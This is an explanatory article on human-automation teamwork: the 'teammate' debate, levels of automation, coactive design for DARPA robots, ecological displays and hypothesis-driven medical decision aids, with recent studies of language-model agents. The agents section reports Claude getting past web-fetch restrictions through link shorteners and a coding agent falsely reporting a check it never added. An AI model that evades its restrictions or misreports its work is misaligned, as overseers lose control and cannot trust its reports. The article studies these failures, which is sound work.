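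If more ice forms on one wing than on the other, the plane tends to roll towards the side that has lost more lift. The autopilot moves the controls the other way to keep the wings level, so the plane's movement doesn't reveal the ice. A copilot flying by hand would probably mention that the plane needed more and more correction. Even if the copilot said nothing, the captain might see the effort and ask about it.

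The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds when the correction passes a fixed threshold. In an invented example, the autopilot can turn the control wheel by up to 30 degrees, and it must turn the wheel one degree further every minute to counter the ice. An alarm at 5 degrees would also go off in ordinary turbulence, so the crew would learn to ignore it. An alarm at 28 degrees would give them two minutes before the autopilot reached its limit, or 20 seconds if the ice began to build up six times as fast. A gauge that shows 15 degrees and rising would give them 15 minutes at the slower rate, if they looked at it.

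Sarter and her colleagues signalled the automation's activity through touch, so pilots depended less on looking. Pilots could stay loosely aware of the automation without interrupting other work, and attend closely only when something was unusual for the situation.

Choosing the right moment to interrupt someone is harder for a machine. At NASA's mission control in Houston, flight controllers would listen to a colleague's voice channel before contacting them, to judge how busy they were and whether the message could wait. A machine needs some equivalent knowledge of the person. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a driving assistant that detects heavy traffic on a road the driver may not be planning to take. If the driver is going another way, the alert only distracts them. They also report a laboratory study of a program that estimated which information mattered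 most to each member of a team. People who received information this way were more productive and felt less overloaded than those using a standard approach.

Some of the challenges conflict. A machine that adapts to its user becomes harder to predict, and the user may hesitate to change their habits if the machine might change too. Gal and Grosz describe a similar problem with software that learns. An update can make the software more accurate on average but still reduce a user's trust, because some predictions the user relied on are now wrong. One research group responded by tailoring updates to individual users.

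### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Woods helped write the ten challenges but was also one of the main sceptics. He and Charles Billings, a specialist in aviation automation, argued that people and machines differ so much in their ability to coordinate that designing teams of both will always be difficult. They especially doubted the value of machines that monitor a person's state and adapt to it. Such a machine might classify a confused pilot as calm because the pilot was silent.

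Klein and colleagues accepted that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into a Basic Compact, though some might one day take part as a young child can. Meanwhile, people would have to make up for what the machines lacked. They also pointed to attempts to narrow the gap, such as using physiological measurements to estimate how a person is coping.

The objection from Billings and Woods applies more strongly to some of the ten challenges than to others. A machine needs to understand people to interpret their signals or judge when to interrupt them, but not to display how far it has turned the control wheel. Designers can therefore make a machine much more observable and directable even if it never becomes good at understanding its users.

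People may not keep their side of the Compact either. Gal and Grosz cite an experiment by Arlette van Wissen and colleagues in which people who negotiated with computer programs trusted them as much as they trusted other people, but treated the programs less fairly.

Clancey, who had reworked MYCIN's knowledge for teaching, objected to the vocabulary of teamwork. He thought true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets someone have their own project rather than just a task, so he preferred to call a machine an "assistant". Klein and colleagues were sympathetic but kept the word "teamwork" because they thought the comparison helped designers prevent coordination failures. They did not want machines to copy every feature of human teams, any more than an aircraft engineer should copy a bird's flapping wings.

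The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has the more practical worry that calling a machine a teammate blurs responsibility. A machine cannot answer for its part of the work as a human teammate can, so people who speak of it as a colleague may lose sight of the designers, managers and users who can. Some writers on automation did use language that invites this confusion. Knee and Schryver, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed that designers should view automated systems as "intelligent team members" if the systems share "responsibility and control" with an operator.

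A defender can reply that the ten challenges divide up the work of coordination, not the blame. Directability in particular makes responsibility fairer, because it gives the person who must answer for a decision a practical way to change it. This reply justifies the design goals, but not the term "team player". Calling MCAS a poor team player describes what was wrong with it, but Boeing decided what it would do and what pilots would know about it. Designers can meet all ten challenges while calling the machine a tool. Coactive design, a later method, starts from how people and machines depend on each other and does not need to settle what to call them.

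The word "teammate" has nevertheless spread. *A Research Roadmap for Augmenting Software Engineering Processes and Software Products* (2025) calls autonomous programming agents "GenAI Teammates". Its list of unsolved problems includes how to settle conflicts between agents and people, and how to help people trust the agents' recommendations only as much as they should.

### How well language-model agents coordinate

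These agents rely on large language models, which generate text and computer code, and they can carry out long tasks by using other software. They have improved most at interpreting what people want. In 2004 Klein and colleagues pointed out that a navigation service could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveller already knows. A language model can accept a request for the least confusing route and prompt the traveller to name familiar roads and landmarks.

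Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, agree that language models have made agents better at interpreting instructions, but find that the models lack a stable picture of the person they are working with. A model may give a plausible account of someone's intentions and then fail to keep to it or to revise it when new evidence arrives. Models have done well on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but their results depend on the wording of the problem. The harder skill is to recognise when an interpretation is too uncertain to act on.

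A personal assistant that arranges someone's week may be right to move a routine appointment without asking but wrong to cancel an important meeting. It is hardly worth having if it asks about everything, but it will sometimes do damage if it never asks. Mirsky and colleagues list the choices open to such an agent, including acting, asking, waiting, refusing and handing back control. They consider how to choose well an open problem, partly because users describe the result they want more clearly than the authority they mean to give.

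People can now redirect an agent in ordinary language, which makes it much more directable, but they also need it to respect limits when nobody is watching. Klein and colleagues favoured "policies", rules that separate software enforces so that a faulty agent cannot exempt itself. Such a rule works only if the agent cannot find a way round it. Under a Basic Compact, an agent blocked by the rule would report that it was stuck. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping, for example by using link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool.

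The most detailed evidence on commitments and status reports comes from AI agents working with other agents. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to the same program, working in its own copy of the code, and the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged their changes and tested both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

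Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced the number of clashing edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents were fairly good at agreeing who would change which lines, especially if one of them sent a plan at the start. They were worse at agreeing what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed the values their code would have to share.

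Khatua and colleagues examined 50 of the failures by hand and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | The agents did not exchange the information they needed, for example because one left a direct question unanswered |

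One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on the report, but the merged code did not contain the check. Such a false report is worse than silence about ice on a wing, because it gives the partner a reason not to look.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, but a later model showed a similar weakness. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive separate requests from different people and may not know about each other. For example, one person wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants it in descending order. Each agent may rewrite the same line to suit its own request, and the merged program then satisfies only one of the requests.

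| Claude Opus 4.8 | Requests that compete for the same code | Requests that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Telling the agents about each other did not help significantly. Letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss and used extra resources. The agents usually wrote about the right things, but they read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then did not follow it. In Clark's terms, some messages failed at the first step because no agent noticed them, and others failed at the last because no agent acted on them.

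It is uncertain how far these results apply to an agent working with a person. Khatua and colleagues suppose that working with a person relies on the same abilities, but their experiment did not test this. A person might repeat an unanswered question, or run the program and find that a feature was missing. That would save the task, but the person would again be checking a machine's claims, the job Woods criticised in 1985.

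The set-up also made coordination harder than necessary. The agents in Khatua and colleagues' study could not see each other's changes, so they lacked the observability that Christoffersen and Woods considered essential. When Mediratta and colleagues had agents take turns, each starting from the other's finished code, the agents succeeded in around half of cases, compared with about a third when they worked in parallel. Seeing the partner's work probably helped, but taking turns also kept the agents from editing the code at the same time.

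A designer can therefore improve coordination without waiting for agents that keep their commitments more reliably. *AECP* (2026) proposes recording what each agent has committed to and checking its code against the record. A programmer who works with an agent can similarly run a test instead of relying on the agent's report. Checking is easiest when people can say in advance what a finished job looks like. It is hard to write a test for whether a meeting is important enough that the personal assistant should ask before cancelling it.

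## The dispute over autonomy and levels of automation

A personal assistant can suggest cancelling a meeting, ask permission to cancel it, or cancel it and mention this afterwards. Engineers have long ranked machines by similar differences, using scales called levels of automation, which rank systems by how much of a task the machine does without the human. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled underwater robots.

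### Ten levels and four stages

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, give the shortened version of the scale that most later writers use:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
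| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto an action before starting it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

MYCIN worked at level 4 because it recommended a treatment and left the doctor to prescribe it. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX function that pushed the plane's nose down, belongs near the top of the scale because it acted without informing the pilots.

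Sheridan and Verplank did not think anyone could yet build a robot to do demanding undersea work by itself. In the meantime, the middle levels of automation offered some of the benefits of autonomy. A person would assign tasks to the machine and monitor it, which they called supervisory control.

A single level of automation does not show which part of the work the machine has taken over. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. MYCIN would rate low on acquiring information, because the doctor typed in the data, high on analysing it, and at the bottom of the scale on carrying out the action. An autopilot that holds a plane at a set altitude would rate high on all four.

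### What the levels can predict

The best argument for such scales is that researchers can vary the amount of automation in an experiment and measure the effect on its users. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). With more automation, people generally performed better while the machine worked properly but worse when it failed. Their workload tended to fall, but they also had less situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The harm was most likely to appear when the machine went beyond analysing information to choosing the action.

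Designers can use findings like these to compare systems. In an invented example, operators using a program that only analyses data handle 95% of normal cases and 80% of machine failures correctly. If the program also recommends an action, those figures become 99% and 50%. The recommendations increase the total number of cases handled correctly unless the machine fails in more than about 12% of cases. If mishandling a failure does ten times as much harm as mishandling a normal case, the recommendations reduce total harm only if the machine fails in less than about 1.3% of cases.

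The pooled experiments support Woods's warning about machines that deliver a finished answer. But they also support the scale, because researchers had to separate the stages to find the boundary between analysis and choice.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

The US military instead used the levels as steps towards full autonomy. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, criticised this in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The Pentagon had asked the board for ways to use autonomy more aggressively, and the board concluded that the armed forces were neglecting proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing. Yet it recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy altogether, after seeing the services spend significant time and money on competing definitions.

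The Defense Science Board objected to levels of autonomy partly because a machine does several things at once. A drone might hold its course without help while an operator steers its camera and a commander approves each target, so it has no single level. The board also argued that the levels drew attention to the computer and away from its work with people. Programmers trying to reach the next level neglected the displays operators needed to check that a vehicle was still following the mission's priorities. The resulting designs were brittle, and the military services had to add staff to make up for their shortcomings.

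The committee proposed replacing levels with three ways of examining a system. Designers would ask how it helps people at each rank, from the operator of one vehicle to the mission commander, and how the division of work changes between phases of a mission. They would also make trade-offs explicit. For example, software that finds the best plan for the situations its designers understood may cope badly in others.

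The report has official standing, but it is not fully independent support for cognitive systems engineering, because it draws repeatedly on Woods's work. It also mainly criticized a misuse of the levels-of-automation scale. Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank's original title limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan later wrote that the levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected". An experimenter who varies the automation of one decision is using the scale roughly as its inventors intended.

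### The seven myths

Woods and three co-authors at a Florida research institute welcomed the committee's findings and extended them. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, reject these beliefs:

1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning new systems.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
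4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
5. A fully autonomous machine no longer needs to collaborate with people.
6. Machines with more autonomy simply replace or multiply human ability.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

Bradshaw and colleagues answer the first myth by separating two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to do a job without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more than their engineers allowed, because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. MCAS, by contrast, had great freedom to act but relied on one sensor, so it could not do its job safely without help. Bradshaw and colleagues call it "under-reliance" when a machine has too little freedom and "over-trust" when it has too much. A machine with plenty of ability and freedom can still cause trouble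 if people do not understand what it is doing.

Even the order of the levels is open to question. A program that only lists options is near the bottom of the scale. But if it leaves the best drug off a doctor's list, and the doctor has no other way to learn of that drug, the program has largely determined the treatment. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the scale does not reliably show who has the power in a decision.

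Bradshaw and colleagues argue that autonomy is relative to a task and a setting, whereas the third and fourth myths treat it as something a machine has everywhere. A thermostat controls the temperature of a house without supervision, but nobody should expect it to work outdoors in Antarctica. In the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government race for driverless cars, some entries could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. Johnson and colleagues note that such a car is fully autonomous if the task is to follow an empty road, but semi-autonomous if the task is to drive through a town. Calling a machine "fully autonomous" therefore means little until the seller specifies the task and the conditions.

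### Why a more capable machine may need more coordination

The fifth and sixth myths concern the people who still work with the automation. Against the fifth, Bradshaw and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a coworker who is excellent at working alone but cannot coordinate with others. Such a person would be a serious nuisance in a fast-moving group. The sixth is the substitution myth, which designers of cockpit automation had already encountered.

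A machine that waits for an instruction at every step keeps its user informed, even if no one designed it to. If it can work alone for an hour, it will make many decisions that the user does not see, and some of them may affect other people's work. Sheridan and Verplank anticipated this in 1978, when they wrote that as computers became more sophisticated, the need for better interaction between people and computers would "increase, not diminish".

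Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, offer two pieces of evidence: US military investment in autonomy had raised operating costs, and pilots usually need longer training for more advanced airliners. Neither shows that capability itself was the cause. The Defense Science Board blamed much of the extra staffing on the rush to get unmanned vehicles into combat before anyone had worked out how to use them.

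The claim that more capable machines create more need for coordination also has exceptions. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement makes sense for some factory jobs, and passenger lifts are another exception. The claim seems to hold when the added capability gives the machine a larger share of a job that people must still direct, finish or rescue.

The argument against the seventh myth relies on what Woods and Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, by which organisations use any improvement to demand more or faster work. If a new autopilot halves the work of flying a drone, a commander may give the operator a second drone. The operator is then as busy as before and has two machines to track. Reductions in workload are therefore hard to keep, but this is not an argument against the autopilot, since the same operator now covers twice the area.

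### Replies to the critics

In *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018), Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended the level-of-automation scales. A designer who discards the word "level" must still decide whether a program should list options, recommend one or act. Critics can show that this decision does not settle many others, such as what the display should look like, but they cannot show that it is unimportant.

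A second exchange concerned the evidence. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested the predicted trade-off with nuclear operators in a realistic simulator and did not find it, as they reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues answered in the same journal that the experiment had not properly tested their claim. Most of the earlier experiments had used simplified tasks, often with students. If the trade-off does not hold for trained crews, designers cannot rely on it where failures are most dangerous.

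The critics also had to offer a better alternative. Bradshaw and colleagues complained that levels of automation give designers too little guidance, but the advice to "support teamwork" gives them even less.

### Coactive design and the hose

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out a method meant to fill this gap. The method starts from interdependence, the ways in which people and machines rely on each other in a shared activity. Some of these are necessary, such as help for a robot that cannot lift a heavy box alone, and others are optional, such as a warning that it has started to rain.

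The designer breaks a task into steps and lists the abilities each step requires. For every step, the designer considers each partner in turn as the performer and rates that partner as reliable, less than fully reliable, able to do only part of the step, or unable to do it. The designer also rates whether the other partner's help would be impossible, essential, useful for reliability or useful for efficiency. The designer then chooses which kinds of help to support and works out what the partners must be able to see, predict and direct.

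The method's inventors used it in a competition to develop disaster-response robots, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They were on a team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. In the first phase, held in simulation in 2013, an operator remotely controlled a humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a tap and turn a valve. The table simplifies the team's analysis of picking up the hose.

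| Step | Who can do it | Who can assist | What they must see | What they must predict | What they must direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hose | The operator | The robot, by sending images and laser readings | The operator needs to see the robot's surroundings | The operator needs to know where the robot will stand once it has the hose's position | The operator places a virtual hose in the robot's map and moves it if it drifts |
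| Balance while walking | The robot | Nobody, because commands arrive at least half a second late | No shared view would help with balance | No forecast would help in time | The robot must balance by itself |
| Position the hand | Either, but neither is fully reliable | Each can help the other | The operator needs to see the hand and the area it can grip | A virtual arm turns red if the real one cannot reach the chosen position | The operator drags the virtual arm to a better position |
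| Check the grip | The operator | The robot, by pausing | The operator needs a view from another angle, because the hand hides the hose | The operator needs to know the robot's next movement | The operator can correct, repeat or skip a movement |

The team used the analysis to decide what to work on during its nine months of preparation. It put great effort into reliable walking, since no operator could rescue a robot that was losing its balance, and did not try to make the robot recognise a hose, which a person could do easily.

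The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay. The team then let the operator step through the sequence and preview each movement. This still fell short, because an operator who spotted a bad movement could only abandon the whole sequence. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip a movement.

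In five competition runs with the hose, the operator used 50 such sequences, half of which ran without intervention. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered each time. These figures are the best evidence for the design because they show people correcting the robot during the work. They do not show how many runs would have failed with a simpler interface.

### What the robotics competition can show

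The Florida team won the simulated phase, which 26 teams entered, with 52 points out of 60. The next two teams scored 39 and 34. Every team controlled the same simulated robot, so better hardware cannot explain the gap. Better walking software, more skilled programmers or a calmer operator could explain some of it. Nobody assigned design methods to teams at random, and the winners had invented the method they credited.

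They did well again with real robots. In *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) report that the team placed first or second in all three phases. Luck is therefore a less likely explanation, but the team carried over much of its expertise from one phase to the next along with the method. They also acknowledge that the schedule left little room for experiments.

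The 2015 finals were even harder to interpret. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*, only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks within the hour. The Florida team came second to a South Korean team. The leader of the third-placed team described a similar division of work between robot and operator to *MIT Technology Review*, which The Robot Report cites, so sharing control did not by itself set the Florida team apart.

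*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own accounts of their errors. A software bug that extensive testing had missed helped cause one of the Florida robot's falls. Small mechanical details also mattered, and robots that combined legs with wheels did well on flat floors. A team's ranking therefore reflects all of these factors as well as the quality of the teamwork.

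Their account supports the school in that operators on many teams wanted to control the robot in several ways, from moving a single joint to selecting a whole task, and to switch between them quickly. But operators on all of the top six teams made major errors, and Atkeson and colleagues concluded that interfaces should show less and offer fewer choices. They suggested that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

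The Florida team's data from the simulated phase support the opposite conclusion. Its operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands in the hose runs, so a designer might have removed the control for individual joints. Johnson and colleagues report that without that control, the team would have failed three of the five runs. An extra option can let an operator finish a task when the usual method fails, but it also gives a hurried operator another way to make a mistake. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to have similar operators use the same robot with different sets of controls.

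### AI agents sold as autonomous

Levels of autonomy have returned in research on AI agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. This avoids the complaint that such scales consider only the machine. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, much as Bradshaw and colleagues separated self-directedness from self-sufficiency.

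The Defense Science Board's other objection still applies. Within one job, a programming agent might read files freely, ask before deleting one, and leave the choice of database to the user. Its user is an observer, an approver and an operator at once. A designer could assign a level to each kind of action instead of to the whole agent, which would bring the scale closer to an interdependence table.

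Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that would state an agent's level of autonomy. A useful certificate would have to specify the setting. In the study by Mediratta and colleagues, two agents working unaware of each other did much worse than one agent handling both requests, so testing one agent alone would have given a buyer a poor idea of how well several would work on the same program.

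Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A single level of autonomy would not show that they gave the agent more freedom at the start but redirected it more often once it was working. They may also have set it harder tasks, which could lead to more interruptions even if they watched it no more closely.

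## Designs proposed in place of the finished answer

A doctor or operator using a decision aid, like someone supervising a programming agent, can step in at the right moment only if they can see that it is going wrong, and a finished answer gives them little to go on. In 1985 Woods pointed to two kinds of aid that researchers were already building instead: a machine adviser that comments on the user's own plan, and a graphic display, which he described as a "conceptual looking glass" for viewing the problem. Both offer warnings, reminders and likely consequences, and leave the decision to the user.

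### Displays that show the state of the problem

In a 1995 chapter, Woods called the theory behind such displays "representation design". The designer works out which relationships and changes matter in the user's work, then arranges the data so that people can see them directly. A reading should appear next to its past values, its expected values and the other readings that give it meaning.

At Three Mile Island, operators read pressure and temperature on separate gauges and had to recall how the boiling point of water changes with pressure. Water boils at nearly 650°F at the reactor's normal pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch, but at about 545°F at 1,000 pounds. A single graph could have plotted pressure against temperature, with a line marking the boiling point and a dot for the present state of the coolant. As the pressure fell, the operators would have seen the dot reach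 the line. The graph would not have shown that a valve was stuck open, but it would have contradicted their belief that the system was filling with water.

Rasmussen, the Danish control engineer, and the engineer Kim Vicente developed a similar idea into a design method. *Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) starts from three ways people control their actions: they use practised skills, follow rules that link a familiar sign to a response, and reason from their knowledge of how a system works. An ecological interface should support all three without forcing people to reason harder than the task requires. The designer describes the plant at several levels, from its purposes, through its flows of mass and energy, down to individual pumps and valves, and the display shows how the levels connect.

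A tank that takes in 10 litres of water a second and releases 6 through its outlet should gain 4 litres a second. If it gains only 1, the other 3 are going somewhere else. A conventional panel has separate indicators for inflow, outflow and water level, and the operator has to do the subtraction. Vicente and Rasmussen called this use of one indicator per sensor the "rote instrument" approach. They wanted "smart" instruments that show the property the operator cares about. An ecological display could draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, and join their ends with a line. The slope of the line shows how fast the level should change, so an operator can see that the level is rising too slowly, even if the designers never considered a leak. The operator still has to find the cause, because a faulty flow meter would produce the same picture.

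In his doctoral thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, Vicente reviewed the literature and found no experiment that had compared a multilevel display of this kind with any other.

Rayo, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2015) later tested a display-based design in medicine. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Alerts and Dynamically Annotated Visualizations*, they randomly assigned 20 physicians to one of two forms of guidance on ordering scans for 11 simulated patients. One group got pop-up alerts that interrupted their work, and the other had a display that stayed on the screen and varied the strength of its guidance. Physicians ordered inappropriate scans 34% of the time with the alerts and 18% with the display, which they also found easier to understand. The difference is large, but physicians often disregard alerts that interrupt them, so a recommendation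 that did not interrupt might also have done better than the alerts.

A new display can also draw people away from information they need. The review *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes how Jungk and colleagues tested an ecological display for monitoring patients. Everyone in the control group identified a simulated blood loss, but three people using the new display missed it. Eye tracking showed that participants relied on the new display almost half the time, and eight never used the traditional monitor beside it. Jungk and colleagues then interviewed anaesthetists and redesigned the display.

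There is also little evidence from real wards. *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance* pooled 20 studies of displays that combine data from several devices, and only 10% of the studies took place in clinical settings. Clinicians reported better performance and less effort with the displays than with paper records, but no type of display proved better than the others.

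### Attention, "what if" questions and criticism

People sometimes decide badly because they miss the data that matter, so Woods proposed aids that help them focus on what is relevant at that moment. An emergency team treating an injured child, for example, hears the vital signs and examination findings read out one after another and can lose track of them. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a display that collects the findings as they arrive and marks whether the vital signs are normal. The team only has to glance at it. One surgeon in training worried that the display might emphasize the wrong finding.

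Mastrianni and colleagues tested the display on 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers, who had limited time to decide whether simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high with the display as with no AI, a difference that could easily be chance. When the display also gave a recommendation at the end of the case, the odds were 1.8 times as high as with no AI, which is unlikely to be chance. The two versions of the display did not differ significantly.

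The recommendation probably explains only part of that gain. After it appeared, providers changed just 16 of 408 decisions from wrong to right. Answers they settled on before it appeared were already right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for early answers with the display alone, even though the two displays had shown the same information up to that point.

A tool for "what if" questions lets people try out a decision before they make it. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, built one for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The doctor selects a plan, and the tool estimates the patient's risk of needing a further drug under that plan and shows how often similar patients received it. The doctor can then compare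 another plan. Twenty-five physicians thought aloud while they used this and other interfaces. The study therefore shows how such information enters a doctor's reasoning, for instance by prompting them to consider an alternative, but not whether it improves treatment.

The virtual arm in coactive design, which turned red when the robot could not reach, was a "what if" tool too, and a robot's reach is easy to calculate. The effect of a treatment is not, because doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients. In an invented set of records, the figures look like this:

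| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Very sick | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Less sick | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

The drug is associated with fewer deaths in both groups, but a tool without data on how sick the patients were would warn doctors against it. Doctors would see only a clear and seemingly reasonable comparison of two plans.

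An aid can also wait for the user's plan and criticise it. Woods cited ATTENDING, a 1983 program that criticised a doctor's plan for managing a patient, and an attempt by Langlotz and Shortliffe to adapt a consultation program to do the same. The doctor enters a plan, and the program points out side effects, conditions the plan requires and steps that must follow it. A plan to give gentamicin, for example, might prompt a reminder to check the patient's kidneys. The doctor has to think before seeing the program's comments, and the program can show nothing if it has nothing to add. But the doctor must have a plan worth criticising and the time to enter it, and the program needs much the same knowledge as one that prescribes.

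### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) proposed a related design for modern machine learning, which he calls "evaluative AI". He illustrates it with two imaginary friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Evaluative AI takes Prudence's approach, which Miller calls hypothesis-driven, rather than Bluster's, which he calls recommendation-driven. When he surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

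The proposal builds on Klein's research into how experts make sense of a situation. They quickly think of a likely explanation, then look for data that support or contradict it. Miller also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on one explanation did poorly and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. On this account, an aid doesn't need to prevent a hasty first guess, as long as it helps people test it.

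Miller's prototype concerns skin lesions, which may have any of seven diagnoses. The program highlights the three likely ones without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can do the same for any other diagnosis. The program still has some of the influence of an aid that gives a single answer, because a doctor is less likely to examine a diagnosis that it has not highlighted.

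Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculated such evidence with a measure called the weight of evidence. It compares how probable a finding is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight = log [ *P*(finding | hypothesis true) ÷ *P*(finding | hypothesis false) ]

Suppose that 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 20% of other lesions. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm gives bleeding a weight of about 1.1, so bleeding is evidence for carcinoma. If 20% of carcinomas itch, compared with 40% of other lesions, the ratio is one half and the weight is about −0.7. If the two findings are independent within each group, a lesion that bleeds and itches has a total weight of 0.4, which multiplies the odds of carcinoma by 1.5.

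The evidence therefore favours carcinoma, but carcinoma may still be unlikely. If only one in ten such lesions is a carcinoma, the evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a probability of about 14%. A doctor who looks only at the evidence may forget how rare the disease is, as Meehl thought clinicians often did. Hypothesis-driven support leaves people to combine the evidence themselves, which formulas do well. It is more likely to help where the user knows something about the case that the program does not.

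Miller limits his proposal to fairly important decisions that people make infrequently, when they have time to explore and are personally responsible for the result. He accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions made in large numbers. He admits that people might ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that they may like the tool he proposes less because it takes more effort to use.

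In early work, Le and colleagues found that people decided more accurately with the weighted evidence than with recommendations or with explanations alone. They also relied less on the machine, though they used it slightly too little. Later tests were less favourable.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people in Britain judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI's outputs were right 70% of the time. Some participants saw a recommendation, with or without extra material, some explored the evidence without a recommendation, and some had no help. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups. The groups did differ in their criterion, the amount of evidence they required before accepting a theme. Benk and Miller measured it as *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *H* is the share of real themes that people accepted and *F*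 the share of false ones. A *c* of zero means no bias either way, and a higher *c* means more caution about accepting a theme. Recommendations lowered *c* by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no help, while exploring the evidence left it about the same.

Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" and point out that an investigator who requires less evidence will accuse more innocent people. In their experiment, however, people began with a *c* of about 1.16, which is very cautious, so the recommendations moved them towards the neutral point. Whether that is a bias or a correction depends on how common the themes were and which kind of mistake is worse.

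The strongest recent evidence against replacing recommendations comes from another study of sepsis treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians complex cases in which the AI was often wrong. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| What the physician saw | Decisions that were optimal | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
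|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
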